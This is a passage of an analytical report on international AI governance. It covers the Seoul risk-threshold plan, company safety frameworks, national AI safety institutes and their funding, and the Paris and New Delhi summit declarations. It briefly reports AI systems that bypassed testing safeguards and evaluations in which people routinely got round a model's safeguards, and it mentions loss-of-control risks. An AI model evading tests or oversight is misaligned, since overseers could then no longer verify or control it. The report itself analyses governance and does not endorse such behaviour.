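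The OECD's account of the session, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, lists open questions about how to measure thresholds, how to build consensus on them and what to do when a model crosses one. It describes the discussions as having "started this urgent process" but does not report that anyone proposed a threshold.

### The Paris statement and after

The statement that countries endorsed at the Paris summit does not mention thresholds. Transformer's *Leaked*, which reproduced a draft dated 30 January 2025, had already pointed out this omission and the lack of any timetable for returning to the subject. The drafters also weakened a sentence about companies' voluntary commitments. Hersey (2025), in *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind*, quoted an early version in which countries committed to "a clear monitoring of the progress achieved". In the final text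 they only "note" the voluntary commitments. The drafters made this change before the summit, since the weaker wording is already in the 30 January draft.

In August 2025, six months after the date in paragraph W3, Schuett and colleagues concluded in their survey paper that it was still unclear which thresholds would be appropriate and how to set them.

None of the published accounts of the consultation, the expert meeting, the panel or the summit mentions a government proposing a threshold for joint adoption, though one may have circulated in private. The EU and the United States had by then put compute thresholds into their own rules, which differed by a factor of ten, but there is no sign that either proposed its figure to the other Seoul countries as a common standard.

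Interest in the idea revived in 2026, after several incidents involving AI agents. In September, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). The text on the Finnish president's website, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), opens with a warning about AI systems that had recently bypassed testing safeguards. Two days after the call appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a UN Security Council meeting for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

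On 9 November 2026, nine governments and nine companies signed another joint text, which appears on the Dutch government's website as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). It is separate from the statement of the 2025 Paris summit. The signatories committed to "a common framework for the evaluation and risk management of frontier models" and listed cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control as its main concerns. They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, which would at least let outsiders compare them. But the signatories set no date, and two and a half years after Seoul there was still no joint threshold.

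Only five of the nine governments had been among the 27 countries at Seoul: Canada, France, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. The United States did not sign. The signatories' list of earlier work to build on included what companies had promised at Seoul, but not the ministers' own plan.

### What the companies accepted

On the summit's first day, the British and South Korean governments had announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine of the original 16 companies are American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. Naver and Samsung Electronics are South Korean, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute are from the United Arab Emirates, Cohere is Canadian and Mistral AI is French. The last, Zhipu.ai, is from China, which was not on the ministers' list. More organizations had joined by 7 February 2025, when the UK government updated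 its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

The text, which is also in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy, asks each company to publish a safety framework on severe risks by the summit in France. That is a named deliverable with a date. The framework has to cover a sequence of steps:

1. The company assesses the risks of a model before releasing it and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
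2. It sets thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, explains how it chose them, and gives examples of situations beyond them.
3. It explains how its safeguards will keep risks below those thresholds, and monitors how close a model is getting.
4. It sets out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. In the extreme, it will not develop or deploy the model at all.

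The last step includes a categorical pledge, but ministers made no comparable pledge themselves. Their threshold would have marked where risks become severe, but they did not say what a government would do when a model reached it. A definition at the end of the companies' text adds a requirement that W3 lacks: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached."

The commitments contain several loopholes. Each company chooses its own thresholds, with advice from its home government "as appropriate", and can set them high to make its promise easier to keep. Companies may withhold commercially sensitive details. They have to explain how outsiders help to check their compliance, "if at all", so a company can meet this requirement by saying that no outsiders are involved. Companies may also change their approach as the science develops, provided they explain why in public.

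The text does not require companies' thresholds to be comparable. Yi Zeng, a Chinese AI researcher quoted in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, argued that they should be "interoperable", so that safety measures at different companies would fit together, but the text does not require this either. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve published frameworks and found commitments so vague that it was hard to tell whether companies had kept them.

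Still, the companies' pledge was easier to check than the ministers', because anyone could see on the opening day of the Paris summit whether a given company had published a framework.

### Why ministers could ask this of companies

The ministers explained their caution in W3 by citing the need to "gather more empirical data" on certain risks, and experts surveyed later in 2024 agreed that reliable ways of estimating risk were lacking. This uncertainty is a good reason to make thresholds provisional, but a weaker reason to set none. Governments had asked companies to choose thresholds within nine months, even though the companies faced the same gaps in the science.

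A better explanation is that each company could write its framework alone. All sixteen could publish different thresholds and still keep their word. Britain had promised in its press release that the 27 governments would set a common threshold, so they would have had to agree on how much danger is acceptable, and one objection could have held up the whole group.

OpenAI had already adopted its Preparedness Framework in 2023, and Anthropic had a similar policy, so their pledge meant continuing or revising existing work. The companies also had direct access to their models and test results, while many of the 27 governments had no leading developer at home and little capacity to test a model themselves.

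Crossing a government threshold would also have had different consequences from crossing a company's. A company that finds its model has crossed a threshold can hold back its own product. A minister who announced that a model had crossed an official threshold would immediately be asked what the government intended to do, possibly about a product made in another country. Because so many companies on the list were American, a joint threshold would have affected firms under US jurisdiction most. The public record does not show whether Washington or anyone else resisted one for that reason.

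Governments have kept turning to companies for this kind of promise. In October 2026 the White House and several leading developers released a voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) described it as a path toward self-regulation. The declaration of November 2026 divides responsibilities in a similar way, with developers who "commit" to build mechanisms that can shut down their models and policy makers who "recognize the need" for laws that settle who is responsible for large-scale damage. Policy makers did commit to one specific measure, confidential channels for whistleblowers, which each government can set up without waiting for the others.

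## Safety institutes and research money, 2023 to 2026

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests AI models or researches their safety. A government could set one up on its own by hiring staff, whereas a joint risk threshold required agreement with other governments. Britain and the United States announced institutes at the time of the Bletchley summit in November 2023, and other governments soon did the same. In autumn 2024, Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* called the institutes "the most concrete outcome" of the summits so far.

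### Why governments chose institutes

An institute gives a minister something to show at the next summit. It has a name, a director and publications, so it counts as a named deliverable under the coding rule. A government can also set one up quickly by putting it inside an existing agency. The US institute, for example, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a branch of the Commerce Department. It had been running for more than two years when a House committee voted in June 2026 to write it into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

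Each government also controls its own institute and can change what it tests without consulting any other state. Brookings noted that the institutes were not regulators. Opening one placed no new duty on any company, so developers had little reason to object.

The institutes also had a practical purpose. TIME reported that Britain and the United States wanted the technical capacity to evaluate the most advanced models themselves. Otherwise, officials would have had to rely on what developers told them.

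| Government | Body | Date |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Safety Institute | Launched November 2023 |
| United States | AI Safety Institute | Announced November 2023 |
| Canada, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea | National institutes | Set up by autumn 2024 |
| European Union | AI Office | Cooperating with the US institute by autumn 2024 |
| Australia, Kenya | Institute or government office | In the international network by November 2024 |

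The last two rows show that even this simple unit is not clearly defined. When the ten launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, they described themselves in its mission statement (2024) as "AI safety institutes and government mandated offices". That wording let a government join without having a body called an institute. TIME nevertheless counted all nine countries as having one.

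### What the count leaves out

The number of institutes and the size of their budgets measure governments' effort, but readers can infer little from them about the institutes' powers, access to models or effect on risk.

In November 2024 the British and American institutes shared preliminary findings from their pre-release evaluation of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They tested its biological and cyber capabilities, its performance on software tasks, and its safeguards against harmful requests. TIME reported that both institutes found people could "routinely" get round the safeguards, as earlier researchers had found with other models. The findings were useful, but neither institute had the power to order a developer to fix such a weakness or delay a release.

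The institutes also depended on companies for access. The US institute had signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI, but developers could decline to sign one. At the network's launch, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he supported mandatory tests of advanced systems but that governments would need to be careful about how they introduced them.

An institute's effect on risk is even harder to measure. When a developer fixes a flaw that evaluators found, the world is probably a little safer, but the institute's budget and staff numbers would be the same if the developer had ignored them. The software that evaluators publish is easier to observe. By autumn 2024 Britain had released Inspect, an open-source platform for testing models, and Singapore had released a testing framework and toolkit. Outsiders can use these tools and judge their quality, but they can't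 tell from them how much danger the institutes have prevented.

### The network launched in San Francisco

In May 2024, leaders at the Seoul summit expressed an "ambition" to develop an international network. Ten members, not including China, launched it in San Francisco six months later, with the United States as chair. In a recorded message to the meeting, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, said the Chinese Communist Party must not get to "write the rules of the road".

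The network's mission statement covers four areas:

- **Research:** members plan to advance research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI and to share the most relevant results "as appropriate".
- **Testing:** they plan to work towards common best practices, which "may include" joint tests and sharing the results of national evaluations.
- **Guidance:** they plan to "facilitate shared approaches", for instance to interpreting tests, "where appropriate".
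- **Inclusion:** they plan to share information and tools with countries at all levels of development, again "where appropriate".

None of the four promises includes a quantity or a date. The hedge weakens the promise on guidance most, because it qualifies the whole promise. In the promise on research, the hedge covers only the sharing of results, so a member that did no research would still have fallen short.

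The members also issued a joint statement on risk assessment, which NIST's *FACT SHEET* summarizes. They agreed that assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible. Reproducibility is the easiest to check, since a second team can repeat an assessment and compare the results. But the six qualities don't specify what result would be alarming. Brookings had argued shortly before the launch that a network would need agreed risk thresholds, as well as testing standards, to make AI safer.

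Experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first joint test, on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, to learn how to run tests together. They tested the model's general academic knowledge, its abilities in several languages, and "closed-domain" hallucinations, which are errors a model makes when it departs from a text it was given to work from. The test did not cover weapons or escape from human control, the dangers that ministers had singled out at Seoul.

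The institutes found that small differences in method, and in how a model had been optimized, could affect test results. Two governments could therefore agree on the score above which a model is dangerous and still disagree about whether a particular model had reached it, unless they also agreed on exactly how to run the test.

### How "more than $11 million" adds up

Alongside the launch, NIST announced that government agencies and philanthropies had committed "more than $11 million", in six parts, to research on the risks of synthetic content, meaning text, images, audio and video generated by AI. The main worries were fraud, impersonation, and sexual images of children or of adults who had not consented.

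| Giver | Public or private | Amount | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, through its aid agency USAID | Public | $3.8 million | One fiscal year | Safe and responsible AI in partner countries, including synthetic content research |
| Australia, through its science agency CSIRO | Public | A$2.2 million ($1.42 million) | Every year, with no end date | Synthetic content research |
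| South Korea | Public | $1.8 million | Every year for four years | Synthetic content research and development |
| Knight Foundation | Private | $3 million | Not stated | Scholarship that fits the network's research agenda |
| AI Safety Fund | Private | $1 million | Not stated | Safeguards in AI models and systems |
| Omidyar Network | Private | $250,000 | 2025 | The research agenda |

To reach the headline figure, one has to count a single year of the Korean money:

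3.8 + 1.42 + 1.8 + 3 + 1 + 0.25 = $11.27 million

Korea promised $7.2 million over four years. Including all of it raises the total to $16.67 million, and if Australia also kept paying for four years, the total would be $20.93 million. The headline figure is therefore conservative in one respect, but it adds annual payments to sums with no stated period, so it is neither a yearly budget nor a full total.

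The total also mixes public and private money. The three private donors account for $4.25 million, or 38% of $11.27 million and 25% of the larger $16.67 million. The AI Safety Fund is a joint venture between philanthropies and leading AI developers, so some of its money may come from the companies whose products the researchers would study. Only three of the network's ten members contributed government money to the total.

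The largest contribution in the first year, USAID's $3.8 million, is also the least specific. The agency set it aside for capacity building, research and deployment in the countries where it worked, and research on synthetic content was only one of the permitted uses. Without the USAID money, the governments' contribution to synthetic content research comes to $3.22 million a year, or 29% of the headline figure. The USAID contribution is also the least secure part of the pledge, because the Trump administration dismantled the agency during the same fiscal year.

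The International Network of AI Safety Institutes later published its *Research Agenda on Risks from Synthetic Content*. Its questions include how well built-in safeguards work, whether watermarks can survive tampering or translation, and how synthetic content affects public trust. Nine members supported the agenda. The United States, which had announced the money and contributed the largest sum for the first year, was not among them. The agenda is "not binding on Network members", who choose their own priorities.

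An honest announcement would have separately stated the new public money per year, the private money, the number of years, and the share restricted to synthetic content, so that readers could compare it with the next one. The published total could rise because a government gave more each year, because it promised the same annual amount for more years, or because a foundation contributed.

### Britain changes the name and adds money

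On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended, Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* set out a focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would work with the Ministry of Defence's science organisation and open a criminal misuse team with the Home Office.

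Ministers presented this as both a new direction and a continuation. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, spoke of a "renewed focus" but also said the institute's work "won't change". The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start. The *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* instead described a government turning towards the use of frontier AI in defence and national security.

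Some evidence supports Hogarth's account. Ten days after the change, a minister warned in a statement, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and called the institute critical to understanding these risks. So ministers had not dropped loss of control when the institute was renamed. However, the institute's published focus now excluded bias, one of the present-day concerns that Britain and the other Bletchley countries had agreed to address.

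In July 2026, the UK government scrapped its technology ministry and moved responsibility for the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, according to MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026). The institute now describes its mission as equipping governments "with a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", and it develops and tests ways to reduce those risks.

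In October 2026 the Chancellor, John Healey, announced an additional £120 million for the institute as part of a package described in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The Treasury didn't say how many years the money covers, so the annual amount can't be calculated.

The same package includes £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. The laboratory will also receive "up to £200 million in AI model credits" from OpenAI and Anthropic. These credits, which pay for the use of the companies' models, can be valuable to scientists, but the companies set the price and no minimum is guaranteed. Adding the two figures to get £300 million would therefore mix cash with credits that may not all be provided.

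### The network drops "safety"

At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the UK government described the change as a response to the network's priorities and the pace of AI development. Britain became the coordinator, and all ten members stayed.

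The narrower name fits what the members have managed to do together. In 2026 they met in Seoul and completed their first guidance on best practice, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance is for outside evaluators and covers four steps:

1. Decide what the evaluation is for, and choose tests that suit that purpose.
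2. Keep results comparable, by paying attention to the settings used to run the model and the criteria used to score its answers.
3. Keep refining the way the model is prompted and equipped, so that the result reflects what it can really do.
4. Keep proper logs, and check for common errors.

The second step addresses the problem the institutes had in their first joint test. The guidance also fulfils part of the original mission statement, in which members planned to work towards common testing practices. Under the coding rule this counts as progress, because a vague plan has produced a document. The guidance came after the members had removed "safety" from their name, and it still leaves each government to decide what to do about a bad result.

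### The American institute acquires a new purpose

The change was sharper in Washington. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

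CAISI would keep part of the safety institute's job, making voluntary agreements with developers and evaluating models for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It would also assess foreign AI systems for hidden vulnerabilities, study the state of international competition and "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

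*Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics* (Carvao, 2025) described the change as a move away from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and competitiveness. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (MacKenzie) called it "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". MacKenzie's description fits the testing, but it is hard to reconcile with the task of resisting foreign regulation. The institute had chaired a network that aimed to harmonize national approaches to safety, and its successor now had instructions to oppose some of the rules other members might write.

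The United States had not broken its promise to open an institute. After the change, the body still existed in the same agency and did some of the same work. A coder who recorded only whether there was an institute would have entered "yes" both in 2023 and after the change.

The budget figures are no better a guide to purpose. They also come from different stages of the U.S. budget process, so each needs a label giving its stage.

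| Amount | What it is |
|---|---|
| Up to $10 million | Congress's allocation for fiscal 2026 |
| $11.0 million | NIST's starting figure for its 2027 request |
| $28.0 million | The administration's request for fiscal 2027 |
| $20 million a year | The ceiling in a House bill for fiscal 2027 to 2032 |
| $100 million a year | A proposed amendment to that bill, which its sponsor withdrew |

Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in Commerce Justice and Science bill* shows that the first figure was an upper limit on one part of the funding for NIST's AI research, which totaled at least $55 million. The House bill would only authorize spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money each year. The bill would also rename the center the Center for AI Security and Innovation, which has the same initials.

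The administration's request would more than double the center's budget while cutting NIST's laboratory programs by about 14%. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) says the extra money would pay for testing, speed up innovation, and promote "global adoption of American AI" and dominance over foreign competitors. Much of the stated purpose is commercial, so the budget increase alone is not a reliable measure of commitment to AI safety.

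Even the larger request is small compared with Britain's. If the Treasury spread its additional £120 million over ten years, the British institute would receive an extra £12 million a year, more than the American center's whole budget for 2026. FedScoop (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accepted that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources".

The center's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months, and the head of NIST became acting director (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). By October the center had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by The Information that the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the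 White House. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) described requests for the center's officials to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence.

The center still had no permanent leader that month and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The center is much harder to judge from outside without published evaluations, which had shown which models the staff tested and what they found, as with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. Outsiders now have mainly its name and budget to go on, and Congress has not settled either. Jay Obernolte, the Republican sponsor of the House bill, called $20 million a year "insufficient" before he withdrew his amendment for $100 million. He conceded that it was "not possible right now to know exactly how much money is required".

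## Paris, February 2025, and New Delhi, February 2026: more signatures, fewer undertakings

France dropped "safety" from the title of the third summit, held on 10 and 11 February 2025, and called it the AI Action Summit. *France's AI Action Summit*, from CSIS, explained that "action" mostly meant the adoption of AI. Safety became one of five themes, alongside AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, and global governance.

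About twice as many countries endorsed the Paris statement as had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, and even more endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later. Neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi declaration contains a sum of money, an amount of computing power, a risk threshold or a deadline.

### Six priorities and three ways to deliver them

In Paris the signatories "affirmed" six priorities: wider access to AI, trustworthy AI, innovation without market concentration, good effects on jobs, sustainability, and better coordination of international governance. Affirming a priority fails the second question of the coding rule, but the statement lists three more specific items under the words "To deliver on these priorities".

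The most substantial undertaking is the Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator, which its nine founding countries "have launched". The launch had already happened, so the only promise is that the initiative "will sustain and support" projects in areas such as data, computing power and auditing. The signatories gave no budget or number of projects.

On energy, the signatories mainly described their own meeting, saying they had discussed AI and energy "at a Summit for the first time". They also welcomed an observatory at the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy policy. The IEA's director, Fatih Birol, announced in a speech that the observatory would open on 10 April 2025, according to Climate Action. The signatories left that date out of their statement, and the work was the agency's rather than theirs.

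On jobs, they "recognize the need" to learn more about AI's effects through a network of observatories, without specifying who would create it.

| Undertaking in Paris | Actor | Verb of action | Quantity or deliverable | Date | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support public-interest AI projects through the platform | Nine founding countries | Yes | The platform | Already launched | No |
| Track AI's energy use | The IEA, not the signatories | No ("welcoming") | An observatory | No | No |
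| Study AI's effects on jobs | Unclear | Weak ("recognize the need") | A network of observatories | No | No |
| Start a UN dialogue and a UN scientific panel | All signatories | Yes ("initiate") | The dialogue and the panel | No | No |
| Address risks to information integrity; continue work on transparency | All signatories | Yes | No | No | No |

Only the fourth row has a clear actor, an action verb and a named deliverable for every signatory. Even there, the countries were reaffirming a commitment they had made at the UN in 2024.

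The signatories "commend" Bletchley and Seoul but do little with those summits' work, including the plan for thresholds. They also do not mention a next summit in the series, although both earlier declarations did.

A late edit to the Paris statement removed a reference to mapping AI governance. Such a map would have been a modest achievement, but outsiders could have asked to see it. A working group of 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups had met for seven months to map the fields and needs of AI governance, according to its co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*. Four days before the Paris statement came out, the draft in the Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) still had the line "We have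 worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance". In the final text, the countries instead "take notes of efforts and discussions" in international forums.

### Counting the signatories

Published counts of the countries that signed range from 57 to 61. The first official release, the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), has 73 numbered entries. The first 58 are countries, but Estonia appears twice, so the list names 57. The other 15 are organisations, including the UN, the university Sciences Po and the AI company Hugging Face.

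The Canadian Prime Minister's copy lists Estonia once and adds Cambodia, which makes 58 countries, or 60 signatories with the EU and the African Union Commission. That is probably why the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* and other press reports referred to 60 countries. The Law Gazette counted 60 national governments plus the two unions, and Climate Action counted 61 countries plus the two. The later figures may include governments that joined after the summit, as New Zealand did with the Bletchley Declaration. Fifty-eight is the safest number because a government published the list and readers can check every country on it by name.

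The statement also mentions participants from "over 100 countries", so more than 40 are missing from the list, and two of these received almost all the attention. Some of the missing countries may have been represented only by companies or researchers.

### Why London and Washington declined

The British government said it "agreed with much" of the text but objected that the statement "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not go far enough on "harder questions around national security". Five months later a minister, Twycross (2025), repeated this explanation in a letter to a member of the House of Lords. She added that Britain had signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity, and still intended to introduce AI legislation.

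The complaint about practical clarity is fair, since most of the statement fails the coding rule. The complaint about security also has some basis. The only risks the signatories promised to address were those to "information integrity". A footnote limits the text to civil uses of AI, but they could still have discussed weapons made with the help of a civilian model, as the ministers at Seoul had done.

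Some observers doubted these were the real reasons. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with. Downing Street denied following Washington, saying "This isn't about the US, this is about our own national interest". UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, cautiously welcomed the refusal, partly because it kept open the chance to work with American partners. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact thought the refusal risked Britain's credibility on safe AI.

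The United States gave no formal reasons, so the best guide is Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit. "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," he told delegates, saying he had come to talk about opportunity (Shivaram, 2025). He warned that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". China was one of the signatories, and Vance also warned, according to DW, that working with authoritarian countries on cheap technology meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master".

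The Law Gazette concluded that Britain and the United States had refused to sign "apparently for contrary reasons", Britain because it wanted a firmer text and the United States because it wanted less regulation. But the statement would not have regulated anyone. Vance's speech explains the administration's general attitude better than it explains which sentence the administration could not accept.

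### The case for a broader agenda

Supporters thought the earlier summits had concentrated too much on remote dangers. Anne Bouverot, President Macron's special envoy for the summit, said beforehand that there was no current evidence of a risk that AI would escape human control. An analysis published by eTrade for all called Paris a success that had brought "much-needed clarity" to the debate by turning from safety to innovation and the public good. It also described the move as a "deliberate reduction in ambition", reflected even in the choice to call the final document a statement.

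A commentator in Tech Policy Press welcomed the change for a different reason. The word "safety" made people associate the British and American institutes with fears of human extinction, the commentator argued, and dropping it would make it easier to defend their testing for real risks, such as cyberattacks and amateurs making biological weapons.

The Australian Department of Industry said the statement "builds on the work of the Bletchley and Seoul Summit Declarations".

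That is hard to reconcile with how France ran the event. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* reported that participants had to present their work on security threats and company safety frameworks in hotels around the city, and that the new *International AI Safety Report* was discussed in a back room. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* said that Paris was supposed to build on Seoul's promises on thresholds and testing and "ignored them entirely".

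Jobs, energy and access are worth discussing because they already affect far more people than the most extreme risks do. They are also easier to measure than catastrophic risk. Governments count jobs every month, and every country measures electricity in the same unit. The broader agenda gave governments more opportunities to include numbers in the text, but they didn't include any on these subjects.

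### The money announced in Paris

The large numbers came from separate announcements around the summit. On the eve of the meeting, Macron said France would announce €109 billion of AI investment. Firstpost's *President Macron reveals private sector investment of 109 billion euros* reported that this was private money. The Canadian asset manager Brookfield intended to spend €20 billion, and financing from the United Arab Emirates might reach €50 billion "in the coming years", including for a one-gigawatt data centre. Together the two could account for €70 billion, or 64% of the total.

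A list of pledges published by Duke FM includes several smaller plans. Fluidstack, a cloud company, had signed a memorandum with the French government to build a supercomputer that would start operating by 2026, with €10 billion for an initial phase. Digital Realty's pledge for data centres around Paris and in Marseille "could reach" €6 billion in total. Equinix planned to invest €630 million.

Many of these figures were upper limits or statements of intent, and they covered different periods. The more basic problem under the coding rule is that investors, not the French state, were promising the money. If every investor had withdrawn, France would have lost the expected investment without breaking any spending promise of its own.

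French public spending on AI is far smaller than the €109 billion. In June 2026, Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced an extra €655 million for computing, research and industry under the France 2030 investment plan, according to Xinhua's *Le gouvernement français annonce 655 millions d'euros supplémentaires pour l'IA* (2026). That is 0.6% of the €109 billion. A French Sénat report put the cost of the whole national AI strategy at €2.4 billion, or about 2%.

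By 2026, Brookfield planned to raise its investment to €30 billion, including facilities near Cambrai in northern France and at Escaudain, according to a list from Euronext. The Abu Dhabi investment company MGX and Bpifrance, the French public investment bank, expected to choose a second AI site soon, at a cost of about €7.5 billion. Because Bpifrance is a public bank, this kind of money is only loosely "private". These updates show that investors were still interested, but not how much they had spent.

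They also make double counting easy. Investors announced new plans at the 2026 Choose France, the government's annual investment summit. *France hosts the G7 with an AI pitch* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the total at €93 billion, while *France attracted over EUR110 billion in AI and data center pledges* (Chang, 2026) put pledges for AI and data centres alone above €110 billion. Up to €75 billion of either figure was a conditional plan by the Japanese group SoftBank. ActuIA described the €93 billion as a "ceiling of maximum scenarios" and listed Brookfield's original €20 billion next to its new increment. Adding the 2025 and 2026 totals could therefore count that €20 billion twice.

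According to Chang, officials and investors told reporters that limited grid capacity and slow approvals could delay construction. Le Monde Informatique's *Choose France* (2026) covered a round of announcements that November, which again included data centres.

The EU's figure was larger. At the summit, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced InvestAI, through which the Commission hoped to mobilise €200 billion. Companies and investors had pledged €150 billion of this, and the Commission wanted to add €50 billion, so the public part was a quarter of the total. RUSI described InvestAI as a €200 billion investment fund, which wrongly suggests a single pot of public money.

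Current AI was much smaller but closer to the statement's text. Africanews (2025) called it a global public-private partnership for projects in the public interest, and Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* called it a foundation. Governments, philanthropies and companies backed it with an initial $400 million, and it aimed to raise $2.5 billion over five years. The signatories could have included a similar amount and period when they described the public-interest platform.

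### New Delhi: ten uses of "voluntary"

The fourth summit, in New Delhi, attracted the longest list of endorsers so far. The United States and the United Kingdom, which had not endorsed the Paris statement, endorsed this one, and China endorsed both. The copy of the declaration from the AI Impact Summit (2026) on an Indian embassy's website lists 87 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. India's foreign ministry lists 90 countries, so three more have probably joined. The endorsers include Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel.

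These governments could agree because the text requires almost nothing of them. The word "voluntary" appears ten times, "take note" six times and "non-binding" three times. Under each of the declaration's seven themes, the countries respond to one or more named initiatives.

| Initiative | What the countries do | How they qualify it |
|---|---|---|
| Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | Take note | "Voluntary and non-binding" |
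| Global AI Impact Commons, a collection of successful uses | Take note | "Voluntary" |
| Trusted AI Commons, a collection of tools and tests, with a guidance note | Recognize its development | "Voluntary and non-binding" |
| International Network of AI for Science Institutions | Take note | "Voluntary and collaborative" |
| Platform for sharing ways to widen access | Take note of its development | "Voluntary and collaborative" |
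| Principles for reskilling and a workforce playbook | Take note | "Voluntary" |
| Principles on resilient, innovative and efficient AI | Recognize that they "would guide us" | "Voluntary" |
| Playbook on AI infrastructure | Take note | A "reference resource" |

Most of these are deliverables, so an outsider can look for the charter or try to use the tools in the Trusted AI Commons. But the countries did not promise to produce, fund or use any of them, and "take note" is even weaker than "welcome". A coder would have to record eight rows of deliverables with no commitment attached.

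The New Delhi signatories say what they "will" do only once, in the preamble: "we will work to foster shared understanding, while respecting national sovereignty". In the conclusion they "remain committed to advancing our shared aspirations" and look forward to turning these into "concrete actions". Both statements express intentions without figures. The Paris signatories had at least promised to start two UN bodies.

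The New Delhi text does not contain the words "safe", "safety" or "risk". Its section on "Secure and Trusted AI" says only that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important", and gives equal prominence to industry-led voluntary measures. At Bletchley, many of the same governments had endorsed a warning of catastrophic harm.

Leaders did not weaken the text at the last minute. A revised draft in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), dated 10 February, already contains all ten uses of "voluntary" and all six of "take note". The final version corrects some spelling and grammar, such as "complimentarily", and adds the endorsers. If any government asked for firmer language, its request had failed at least nine days before the countries adopted the declaration.

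Britain's endorsement is hard to reconcile with the reasons it gave in Paris. If it wanted practical clarity on governance and hard answers on national security, it should have found the New Delhi declaration less acceptable than the Paris statement. Perhaps the government decided that a document with so little in it was not worth refusing, or put more weight on good relations with the host.

The American change is easier to explain. The Paris signatories reaffirmed their commitment to the UN panel and dialogue, but the New Delhi declaration mentions neither. The United States publicly objected to both the panel and the dialogue in the same month that it endorsed the declaration.

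### A promise kept: the UN panel and the Global Dialogue

Governments first agreed to create the two bodies in the Global Digital Compact, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 2024. The Paris signatories restated the promise without specifying a date, size or funding. The Assembly then supplied most of these details.

Resolution 79/325, adopted on 26 August 2025, set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, according to Minkara. The panel has 40 members and must publish an annual report. The resolution also scheduled the first two sessions of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027, in a passage that ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) reproduces. Because the Assembly specified these details, anyone could check whether the UN had delivered.

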